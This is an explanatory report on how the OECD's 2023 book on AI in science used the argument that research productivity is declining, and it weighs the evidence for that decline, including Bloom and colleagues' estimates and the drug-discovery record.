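# The declining research productivity argument in the OECD's work on artificial intelligence in science

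## What did the OECD argue about research productivity and AI?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. Its members are mostly rich democracies, and its staff collect statistics, compare national policies and advise governments. On science it works through the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP), where delegates of the member governments discuss and approve reports. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, published in June 2023, contains 34 essays, an executive summary and a long overview chapter. Most of the book surveys what AI does, or might soon do, for researchers. It also argues that governments should care about this, and part of its argument is a claim from economics that each new advance takes more research than the last.

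Research productivity is the progress made per unit of research effort, which is usually measured in money or people. If 100 engineers improve a battery by 5% a year, and a generation later the same 5% takes 400 engineers, research productivity has fallen by three quarters even though the battery is improving at the same rate.

A common measure of an economy's progress is total factor productivity (TFP), its output per combined unit of labour and capital. If output grows by 3% in a year while labour and capital together grow by 2%, TFP grows by roughly 1%, and economists often treat that remainder as a sign of better technology. But Alistair Nolan, the OECD analyst who wrote the overview chapter, points out that TFP can also change for reasons unrelated to science, such as how readily workers move from place to place. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the paper behind most of the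 recent worry about research productivity, still relies on TFP. In it, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of American TFP by a wage-adjusted count of researchers and found that the result had been falling for decades.

### Where the book came from, and who stands behind it

The project began before the current wave of language models. According to the book's foreword, the Fondation IPSEN, which the French drug company Ipsen set up, agreed in late 2019 to give the OECD financial support for work on AI and the productivity of science. One motive, also given in the foreword, was that some scholars had argued that the productivity of science might be stagnating or even declining. The OECD also wanted to update and expand its earlier work on the subject, which included a 2018 chapter on AI and machine learning in science.

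The first product was a workshop, "AI and the Productivity of Science", which ran from 29 October to 5 November 2021 and gathered more than 80 experts. The book followed the same plan. Its first part, "Is science getting harder?", contains the essays that try to measure research productivity. The other four parts cover AI in science today, the near future, public policy, and developing countries. Some of the essays predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so Nolan had to add remarks about it in his overview. The book therefore describes what AI could do in roughly 2022, and much of that description is out of date.

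At its session of 22-24 March 2023, the CSTP approved only the book's executive summary and overview chapter. The essays are the responsibility of the people who signed them, and in the book's legal notice the OECD (2023) asks readers not to report them as the views of the organisation or its members. (The notice covers "Parts I to IV", though the book has five parts. This is presumably a slip, since the committee did not approve the essays on developing countries either.) The approved and unapproved parts are a little less separate than this suggests, because OECD staff and CSTP delegates commented on the essays and the approved chapter summarises every one of them.

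Individual economists, some of them in essays for the book, found that research productivity is falling, so it is inaccurate to cite this as an OECD finding. The delegates approved a chapter that relays those findings, along with objections to them and one Italian team's evidence that academic productivity is rising.

### The argument of the overview chapter

Long-run productivity growth depends on innovation, which draws on basic research, and Nolan treats this as established economics. He says the issue is pressing now because of the economic effects of COVID-19, sluggish economies in most OECD countries, rising public debt and ageing populations. He cites an estimate that industries relying on physics research contribute more to Europe's output than retail and construction combined. An International Monetary Fund analysis of patents also suggests that basic research spreads to more sectors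 and countries than applied commercial research, and for longer.

Nolan then turns to scholars who think that research productivity is falling. Nolan notes that the biologist Bentley Glass wrote as early as 1971 that "the endless horizons no longer exist". The recent attention comes from work by Bloom and his colleagues and from similar papers. Nolan relies on Matt Clancy for an assessment of the evidence. Clancy reviewed the studies in an essay for the book and concluded that research productivity is difficult to quantify and open to dispute, but that science has become harder by some measures.

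In Nolan's account, three things follow if the scholars are right and nothing else changes. Governments have to spend more to keep useful scientific output growing at its existing rate. Answers to global problems may take longer to arrive. And the same investment as today will produce ever fewer new findings to draw on when something unforeseen happens, such as a new contagion or crop disease. The first consequence is an alternative to the other two, because a government that spends enough to keep up its rate of progress avoids both the delays and the shortage of new findings. Most governments would presumably spend somewhat more and still face some of both.

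Nolan collects eight explanations that researchers have offered for the decline, ranging from bad incentives to the size of the scientific literature. He reasons that each explanation shows where a tool might help, and names uses of AI that could ease most of these problems. He doesn't claim that AI has reversed the trend anywhere. He writes that AI contributed little to research and treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some of its widely hailed achievements may matter less than people think.

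Finally, the chapter argues that AI's contribution to science falls well short of what it could be, and that governments can do a good deal about this. Its proposals include programmes that bring AI specialists together with other scientists, access to high-performance computing for researchers who cannot afford it, laboratory instruments that can exchange data, and new training for students. Useful technologies often spread without state help, so the argument also needs to show why government action is necessary here. The chapter does this only case by case. For example, Ken Forbus thinks, in his essay, that a large, open store of commonsense knowledge for AI systems would benefit everyone but lies beyond the usual research horizons of private firms.

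### How firmly does the chapter assert the decline?

Nolan treats the claim that research productivity is declining with caution. He writes of a "purported" stagnation and an "alleged" decline, attributes the claim to "some scholars", and puts its consequences in the conditional ("If science were indeed to become harder"). That conditional is slightly more cautious than the evidence behind it, since Clancy concludes that science has already become harder on some measures. Nolan also warns that the essays on computer chips, crops and medicines, the three best-known examples from Bloom and his colleagues, give a less clear-cut picture.

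He explains near the beginning that the claim is about progress in science becoming harder to achieve. This can be true even when progress isn't slowing, as in the battery example above.

The rest of the chapter does not quite keep to this. Nolan refers elsewhere to "claims of a slowdown in science", and he uses "stagnation" and "decline" more or less interchangeably, as the foreword also comes close to doing. But the three consequences follow only if research productivity falls. If it merely stagnated, a constant number of researchers would still deliver a constant rate of progress. A careful reader can work out what Nolan means, but a hurried one could easily conclude that science has slowed down.

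### Does the case for AI need the decline?

Declining research productivity is the last of three reasons Nolan gives for wanting more productive science, and his case rests mostly on the other two. The first is economic growth, and the second is that people lack knowledge they badly need. After decades of climate modelling, researchers still cannot say with confidence when some changes, such as the melting of the West Antarctic ice, become irreversible. Some 55 million people live with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and the cause of Alzheimer's remains unknown. More than 70 years after the first publications on the subject, researchers do not fully understand how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* consumes sugar for energy, which is one of the most basic processes in biology and important for industry. The most recent class of antibiotics dates from 1987.

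These would be reasons to speed up science even if research productivity had been flat for a century. Nolan himself leaves the decline out of his conclusion, where he restates the case for AI in terms of economic productivity, critical areas of innovation and global challenges.

Declining research productivity is a reason to prefer a tool like AI to the obvious alternative of hiring more scientists. A government could sustain its rate of progress with the same number of researchers if their productivity were constant, but if it is falling, the government needs a larger workforce every decade. Anything that raises each researcher's output therefore becomes more attractive. This reasoning isn't explicit in the chapter, but it seems to be the best explanation for why the decline is discussed there.

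The reasons also overlap. Nolan opened *Artificial intelligence in science*, his slides for a summit in Berlin in September 2023, with a chart of slower TFP growth across OECD countries. He followed it with charts on ageing and dementia, then asked, "Is science getting harder?" He used the slower TFP growth as part of the argument from economic growth. But Bloom and his colleagues measure research productivity by dividing TFP growth by research effort, so when TFP growth slows, their measure also falls unless research effort shrinks to match. Treating the two as separate evidence therefore counts the TFP slowdown twice.

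### What happens to the hedges in the shorter texts

Few ministers will read a chapter that summarises 34 essays, so the content of the shorter versions matters. The executive summary, the other text that the CSTP approved, leaves out the decline in research productivity along with the caveats about it. The OECD opens the summary by stating that AI might do more good for the economy and society by making research more productive than in any other role, then turns to growth, innovation and global challenges. In the official abstract, the OECD mentions only "changes in scientific productivity", which could mean a rise or a fall.

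The argument also appears in *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*, an article written to present the book and published on OECD.AI, the organisation's AI policy website. It is again the last of three reasons, under the heading "Science itself may be becoming harder". The hedging is weaker here. The article omits the words "purported" and "alleged", Clancy's warning about measurement, and the explanation that harder progress need not mean slower progress. It keeps the conditional and treats the decline as a "possibility" to which Bloom and his colleagues have drawn fresh attention. This does not overstate the case, but a reader who meets the argument only here would not learn how contested the measurements are. The article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are its authors' own, so it has less official standing than the two texts the committee approved.

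### The framing after 2023

The OECD's clearest later use of the argument is in its *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, a review of trends in science policy. According to the OECD (2025), the CSTP approved the whole work on 19 September 2025, so its status is simpler than that of the 2023 work.

The fourth chapter, the OECD's *How science systems need to adapt to support transformative change* (2025), refers to an increasing debate about the scale of public investment in science and about whether the productivity of science is declining, and cites the 2023 book. Two years after that book, the decline was still a matter of debate in the committee's own publications. However, the meaning had shifted from progress per unit of research effort, as the chapter describes the productivity of science as "costs vs. economic returns". Scientists could make as many discoveries per head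 as ever while the economic returns fell, for example because companies were slow to use the discoveries.

The remedy had also changed. Right after mentioning the debate, the OECD turns to insecure jobs and short-term incentives, which appear to have made science averse to risk, and to the programmes many countries now use to fund bolder research. It discusses AI separately, in a passage on digital skills and in a box where it says AI has the potential to "amplify scientific productivity" by lowering costs and making research more efficient. The OECD does not present AI in that box as the answer to a decline, so both halves of the 2023 argument remain but are no longer connected.

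Nolan himself co-wrote the next chapter, the OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), on the merging of fields such as synthetic biology and quantum technology. Its introduction presents AI as the technology that speeds up this merging, a case for AI that doesn't depend on a productivity problem. Another OECD presentation, by Guellec and Vincent-Lancrin (2026) in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Scientific Research*, comes from the organisation's work on digital education. Its outline covers generative AI's rapid spread among scientists and its effects on creativity, reliability and publishing, but has no heading for falling research productivity.

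The original pairing of declining research productivity with AI as a possible remedy persists outside government. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, begins with the concern that ideas are getting harder to find and moves directly to the optimism that AI could reverse the trend. Juan Mateos-Garcia, one of the study's three leaders, co-wrote an essay for the OECD's 2023 book, though on a different subject, the narrowing range of methods in AI research.

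## Is research really becoming less productive?

Most of the case for a decline rests on one equation, which Bloom and his colleagues took from the theory of economic growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) test this assumption in the working-paper version of their study. If it holds, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

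The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it isn't a headcount. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, his review for the OECD book, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends USD 20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns USD 20 000 a year, and USD 80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns USD 80 000. The effective number is 1 000 in both years, although spending has quadrupled. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists in each year. Dividing by the wage prevents a rise in scientists' pay from looking like a rise in research. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if they earn less.

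The choice of wage affects the result somewhat. Bloom and colleagues use the average earnings of graduates, which may have risen too slowly if universities now admit less able students. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), they let the wage grow one percentage point a year faster, and the fall in research productivity for the American economy shrinks from 5.3% to 4.1% a year.

### What the calculation finds

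The best-known result concerns Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, and used patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the doubling time stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which spending they include. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the figure of 18 in the published version.

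For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in total factor productivity (TFP) with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or by half about every 13 years. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Films and music don't seem to drive the result, because a direct count of American researchers grew at a similar pace.

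The other cases vary a good deal, as a selection of the results from Bloom and colleagues shows.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
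| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2% |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% |

The crop figures count research on both seeds and crop protection. When only seed research is counted, research productivity falls faster for corn (9.9% a year), and for cotton it falls by 3.4% a year instead of rising.

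The medical results are among the weaker ones. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measure output as years of life saved and effort as the number of scientific papers or clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, years saved per paper on cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2, while years saved per clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8. Both measures rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Papers are also an odd measure of effort, because researchers under pressure to publish can split the same work into more papers.

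The firm-level results have a different weakness. Bloom and colleagues divide growth in a firm's sales, workforce, market value or sales per worker by its research effort, and find that research productivity falls by about 9% a year across these measures. But young firms often grow fast and then slow down as they fill their markets, which would lower the ratio even if their research were as productive as ever. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Including them, with growth set to 1%, makes little difference, but it doesn't correct for growth slowing as firms mature.

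### Germany, China and Japan

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the firm-level method to two more countries in a 2020 paper, which they summarise for the OECD book in *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*. Their German data cover 1992–2017 and include many small private companies. Research productivity fell by 5.2% a year across the 1 121 firms that they could follow for two decades. They call this remarkably similar to the American figure, but that figure is for the whole economy. The American decline measured firm by firm is much steeper.

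Among 516 listed Chinese firms, research productivity fell by 23.8% a year between 2001 and 2019, a rate that would halve it about every three years. This is probably weak evidence that ideas are running out. The firms' research effort grew by 21.9% a year as China moved from copying foreign technology to developing its own, and hardly any company could have raised its growth rate that fast. When Boeing and Hünermund looked only at the latest decade, they found a fall of 7.3% a year.

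According to Nolan, Tsutomu Miyagawa found a similar decline in Japan. Clancy reports that an earlier study by Miyagawa and a co-author, which covered a wider set of countries and industries for 1996–2015, also found that research productivity generally fell, with some exceptions. These studies make it unlikely that the decline is unique to the United States. They are weaker evidence that the method is sound, because they use much the same method. Boeing and Hünermund point out, for instance, that it can't distinguish growth that comes from a firm becoming more productive from growth that comes from taking a rival's customers.

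### Does one number capture a technology?

Henry Kressel argues in his essay for the OECD book that transistor density is a poor guide to progress in computing. He agrees that shrinking transistors has become harder, but engineers have improved energy efficiency and begun to stack circuits in three dimensions, and Moore's law reflects little of this. Kressel thinks there is no reliable general measure of progress in computing because computing systems differ so much in size and purpose.

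This objection to the figure of 18 is fair, but Bloom and colleagues partly answer it in their appendix, where they replace transistor density with TFP growth in the semiconductor industry. TFP growth should reflect any improvement that makes chips cheaper or better. By this measure, research productivity still falls by 4.4% to 4.6% a year, depending on the wage series.

Crop yields have a similar problem. Almost all American corn now carries a gene that protects it from the weedkiller glyphosate, which makes weeds cheaper to control but doesn't necessarily raise yields. Clancy therefore also looks at TFP in American agriculture, which includes such savings, and finds a slowdown there as well. But he suggests this may be partly because spending on agricultural research stagnated for much of the late 20th century. To the extent that this is right, farming slowed because it got less research,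 and research productivity need not have fallen.

### Percentages or amounts?

Clancy uses corn to show how much measured research productivity depends on the definition of progress. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. This increase is 1.5% of the 1980 yield of about 100 bushels, but only 1.0% of a yield of 150 bushels. Between those two yields, research productivity falls by a third under Bloom and colleagues' definition, which uses percentage growth, but stays the same if progress is measured in bushels added per year.

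Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the working paper, raised the question of why percentages should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues chose them because growth models define ideas as proportional improvements, and because economists want to know what sustains a steady percentage rise in living standards. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon goes further and argues that TFP itself rises by roughly constant amounts. If so, its percentage growth rate should be expected to fall.

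Measuring progress in absolute amounts rather than percentages, however, removes only part of the decline. If American TFP has grown by about 1.5% a year, the average that Bloom and colleagues give, it has roughly tripled since the 1930s, which reduces the 41-fold fall in research productivity only to about 14-fold. Clancy's corn example gives a very different result because it holds research effort constant, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on corn rose at least fivefold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues already count amounts (drugs approved and years of life saved) and still mostly find a decline.

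Chips are the main exception. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times, so each effective researcher now adds over 100 000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971. Measured by percentage growth, however, chip research has become 18 times less productive. Percentage growth seems more sensible here, since an extra thousand transistors transformed a chip in 1971 and would be imperceptible today, but using it is still a choice about what to value.

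### What about entirely new technologies?

In a 2021 critique that Clancy discusses, Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology. Breeding a faster horse may get harder every year, but this matters little once someone has invented the car. A study of horses, or of transistors, would find falling research productivity even if inventors were doing as well as ever.

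Bloom and colleagues consider the extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from new ones. The new products should show up in economy-wide growth, but the figures for the whole economy still imply a 41-fold decline in research productivity. Clancy adds that medicine has moved through antibiotics, chemotherapy and mRNA vaccines, yet saving a year of life has taken more and more research.

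Guzey and Rischel reject TFP as a measure of innovation, so the first reply won't persuade them. Clancy gives them some support by citing the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the slowdown in American TFP since 2000 to consumers spending more on services. But even if TFP growth had not slowed, the rise in research effort alone would have produced a 23-fold decline in research productivity. The objection therefore has to be that TFP leaves out most of the value of new technologies, and that the share it leaves out is growing.

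Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge a possible flaw in their argument. All the additional research may have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They think this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people inventing new products stays the same as the population grows. Their reason is theoretical, and they leave the possibility for others to investigate.

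### Are ideas scarcer, or worth less growth?

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything that keeps a good invention from raising output, such as weak competition or slow adoption, looks like a fall in research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine separately how many patents firms got from their research and how closely firms' growth followed their patents. They use American patents linked to census records of private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

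In the first step, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level. Trivial patents don't seem to explain the rise, since citations from other firms' patents also rose per dollar. So did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, though they surged and fell back along the way. Among listed firms alone, however, patents per dollar ended lower than they began. Much of the earlier research used listed firms, whose share of American patents has been shrinking.

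Fort and colleagues also found that when a firm raised its research spending by 10%, it tended to get about 2.5% more patents early in the period and about 4.6% more by the end. They then tested whether the average firm was getting fewer patents than its research would predict, using several measures of patents and research. Only two of 18 tests show a clear decline, but one of those two uses the most obvious measures, patents granted and research spending.

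The second step, from patents to growth, hasn't weakened either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first five-year period and 3.7 points faster in the last. The decline since the early 1990s has been in the growth that firms' own patents, size and age don't explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less than before from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on a 2025 draft of the study, attributes the decline to markets no longer shifting business towards the most productive firms. The patent data are compatible with both explanations but don't test either.

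This contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because the measures of productivity again differ. Suppose that 10 researchers add 10 patents a year to a stock of 100. Each produces one patent, and the stock grows by 10%. Later, 20 researchers add 30 patents a year to a stock of 400. Each now produces 1.5 patents, but the stock grows by only 7.5%. Patents per researcher have risen by half, while percentage growth per researcher has fallen by more than 60%.

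Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. They report that growth in the total stock has sped up over the period, with large swings, which counts against a steady decline in new ideas. But research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, stays constant only if the growth rate rises in proportion to research effort. Research spending in Fort and colleagues' data nearly tripled, and they don't show that the growth rate of patents did the same.

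Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. A firm may patent more because the law has changed or its lawyers have become more active. The steady link between patents and growth is some evidence that patent counts are still meaningful, but it is a correlation, and unpatented ideas could still be getting scarcer.

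If Fort and colleagues are right, adding researchers may do less for growth than Bloom's equation implies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, uses this argument to question the hope that AI will raise growth by doing the work of many researchers, since the main constraint may lie elsewhere. Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the Economic Innovation Group.

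### From industrial research to science

The OECD book is about science, whereas most of this evidence concerns companies and their products. Kieron Flanagan, Barbara Ribeiro and Priscila Ferri object to this in *AI and scientific productivity*, their essay for the book. They complain that the debate switches between different meanings of "science" and "productivity". Companies carry out almost three-quarters of research and development in OECD countries, and most of that isn't basic science. "Productivity" can mean papers per scientist, important discoveries or successful products. The links between basic science and industrial innovation are indirect, so a fall in one doesn't necessarily mean a fall in the other.

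Evidence about science itself is harder to interpret. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable through the 20th century and has risen slightly since, though each paper may now contain less. He also reports that the share of science Nobel Prizes awarded for work published in the previous 20 years has fallen from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%. This may be because recent discoveries are less impressive, or because there is a growing backlog of older discoveries that deserve a prize.

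In *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Staša Milojević measures the range of topics that scientists study by counting the distinct phrases among 10 000 taken from the titles of about 3 000 papers. The range grew for most of the 20th century, but since 2004 it has grown more slowly and in some years not at all. Physics, astronomy and biology are still expanding, while medicine has contracted since about 2009. Milojević accepts that a field that concentrates on a few problems might solve them sooner, but warns that fewer new ideas now could slow progress later.

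Giovanni Abramo and Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo found evidence of rising academic productivity in Italy, which they measured using publications and citations. Their evidence conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' findings only if more papers and citations mean proportionally more knowledge.

Perhaps the most widely reported evidence comes from Michael Park and colleagues, who found that papers and patents have become less "disruptive". A paper scores highly on their measure if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work obsolete. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that a paper with no references in the database can get the highest possible score by default. Missing references are more common in older records, so better record-keeping would make science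 look less disruptive over time. They found that most of the decline disappears when these papers are excluded, while Park and his co-authors maintain that a substantial decline remains. Until this dispute is settled, the finding adds little to the case that research is becoming less productive.

Researchers mostly don't report a decline. Flanagan and his co-authors cite a 2022 European Commission study in which only 15% of the experts surveyed thought that research productivity had fallen over the past decade, and more than half thought it had risen. The respondents may well be right about how much a scientist gets done in a year. Bloom and colleagues instead measure percentage economic growth per scientist, which few researchers are in a position to notice.

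## Can AI remove the causes of the decline?

The eight explanations in Nolan's overview chapter come from different researchers. He doesn't rank them or estimate how much of the decline each accounts for. For six of them, he points to a use of AI, usually one described in an essay elsewhere in the book.

| Suggested cause | AI use that Nolan offers |
| --- | --- |
| Citation counts reward safe, incremental work | Automated fact-checking; AI in peer review and funding |
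| Companies do less basic science | Faster research that fits commercial timescales; new firms that do basic science for larger ones |
| Discoveries cost more (a new supercollider might cost EUR 21 billion) | Laboratory robots and AI research assistants |
| Breakthroughs need larger teams, which seem less likely to make fundamental discoveries | Tools that help large groups and volunteers work together |
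| Scientists read only about 250 papers a year | Software that searches and summarises papers |
| Important papers go unnoticed in very large literatures | The same software |
| Friction between disciplines | None |
| A finite stock of laws to discover | None |

The omission of disciplines looks like an oversight, because Forbus proposes knowledge bases that connect scientific fields. Another essay describes software that combines "A affects B" from one article with "B affects C" from another to suggest that A affects C.

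The finite stock of laws is a harder problem, because each discovery, such as that of DNA, can be made only once. AI might help people reach the remaining discoveries sooner, but this would offset the decline without removing its cause. If research productivity halves every 13 years, as Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, a tool that doubled every researcher's output would offset 13 years of decline.

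Some of the remedies are also a poor match for the causes they are meant to remove. Fact-checking software can catch false papers but not trivial ones that are true. Tools for large groups help big teams function, but the complaint is that big teams are less original.

AI could make the first and sixth causes worse. Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who helped build the AI research assistant Elicit, warn that language models may become good enough to write papers before they can evaluate arguments well. Academics who need to publish would then have a reason to produce more weak papers, and the literature would grow even faster. The cost of discovery could rise too. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri cite survey evidence that the cost of staying at the leading edge of research tends to grow faster than new technology reduces it.

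### Eroom's law

Drug research is a good test of these hopes because its tools have already improved enormously. In his essay for the OECD book, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that DNA sequencing, the automated screening of compounds and computational chemistry appeared or became orders of magnitude cheaper between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold. Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

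Drug approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and have since doubled, so the hundredfold fall comes from higher spending. Bloom and colleagues found a much slower decline for new drugs, 3.5% a year, partly because they divide spending by wages, which have risen faster than prices.

Scannell thinks the most important cause is the growing supply of cheap generic drugs. When a drug's patent expires, its price often drops to about a tenth, and the drug works as well as before. A new antidepressant therefore has to compete with good ones that cost very little. Generics rose from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. Cheap generics are good for patients, but they push companies towards diseases that have resisted research for decades, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

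These diseases also tend to have poor models, which are the animals, cell cultures or computer simulations that researchers use to predict whether a drug will work in people. A good model ranks candidate drugs in the same order as trials in patients would. Scannell argues that accurate ranking matters more than being able to test a hundred times as many candidates. The best models are largely no longer needed, because they led to effective drugs that are now cheap generics. Companies have little reason to pay for new models, since competitors can freely use a biological mechanism once a trial has shown that it works.

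In Scannell's account, drug researchers have plenty of untried biological targets and a practically infinite number of compounds, but they lack a reliable way to find out which ideas are good without an expensive trial. Scannell therefore expected AI to help, but to raise the industry's productivity only modestly in the near term. AI was making the most progress in chemistry, which is rarely the rate-limiting step. It was least suited to the hardest diseases, where much of the published data is wrong or irrelevant.

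### How much does it help to speed up one stage?

Suppose one stage of research accounts for 20% of the cost of a new drug. If AI makes that stage free, the drug costs 80% as much as before, and the same budget pays for 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many drugs. More generally, removing a share *s* of the cost multiplies output per dollar by 1/(1 − *s*), so AI would have to remove 90% of the cost to multiply it by ten.

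This limit holds when AI makes a stage cheaper and changes nothing else. AI could do more by picking better candidates, because companies spend a great deal on drugs that fail later. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) allow for this in a working paper that is also called *AI in Science*. They treat research productivity as the product of four terms:

research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

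The design term is the chance that a test of a proposed design succeeds. If AI doubles that chance, researchers need half as many tests for each success, so research productivity doubles even if testing is no faster.

Agrawal and his co-authors simplify by assuming that a single test settles whether a design works, but a drug has to pass several. Phase I trials mostly check safety in a small group, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands of patients. If AI produces safer molecules that pass phase I more often, companies need fewer candidates for each approved drug and spend less on the work up to the end of phase I. They still need as many phase II and phase III trials per approval. If the work up to the end of phase I accounts for 40% of the total cost, raising the phase I success rate by a quarter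 increases output per dollar by only about 9%. Choosing better biological targets would save money on phase II as well, so it would be worth considerably more.

### AI-designed drugs in the clinic

The clinical results so far mostly fit Scannell's forecast. Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies up to 2023, and *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their figures. Of 24 compounds with phase I results, 21 succeeded, or about 87%. In phase II, four of ten succeeded, close to the industry's usual rate. A 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, takes this to mean that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but doesn't yet help much in choosing which biology to target.

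That is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The advantage in phase I is also uncertain, because it is large compared with the historical range of 40–65% that reviewers usually quote, but smaller compared with the FDA's rough figure of 70%. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues object that most of these programmes concern well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

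The most encouraging case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the biological target and to design the molecule. Buntz (2025) reported in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that lung function improved by 98.4 mL in a phase IIa trial with 71 patients. This is some evidence against the view that AI helps only with chemistry, but the trial was small. By July 2026 the drug was moving into a 52-week phase III trial in China, according to PharmaVoice.

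Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. This is a big improvement at an early stage, but the trials that follow still take years.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, is further along. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it beat an existing Bristol Myers Squibb drug in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide on it in March 2027. But both drugs act on the same protein, so zasocitinib is a better compound for a known target. It also may not count as an AI discovery, since its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

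*AI in Drug Discovery*, a review from June 2026, lists setbacks at Recursion, Exscientia and BenevolentAI, three of the best-known companies in the field. As of November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

These results are limited evidence about current AI, because a drug with phase II results today usually began as a project several years ago, with much weaker software. Trials won't be able to show whether the models of 2026 choose better targets until the 2030s, and this delay is an example of a rate-limiting step.

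AI can also help with clinical trials. Joshua New's essay for the OECD describes software that picks trial sites and finds suitable patients. This could save a useful amount of money, since an average trial cost USD 19 million in 2018, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients improved.

### What has AI done to scientists' work?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of the question, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It identified about 311 000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used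 AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't.

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then compared the spread of samples of papers with and without AI. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Scientists who built on the same AI work also engaged 22% less with one another's papers. The availability of data explained where scientists used AI, but funding and the original importance of a topic did not.

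The gains for individuals are probably overstated, because ambitious scientists at rich universities may both adopt AI early and publish a lot. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't rule out differences in talent or resources that hadn't yet shown up. The narrowing is also a correlation, and a fairly small one. More papers don't necessarily mean proportionally more knowledge.

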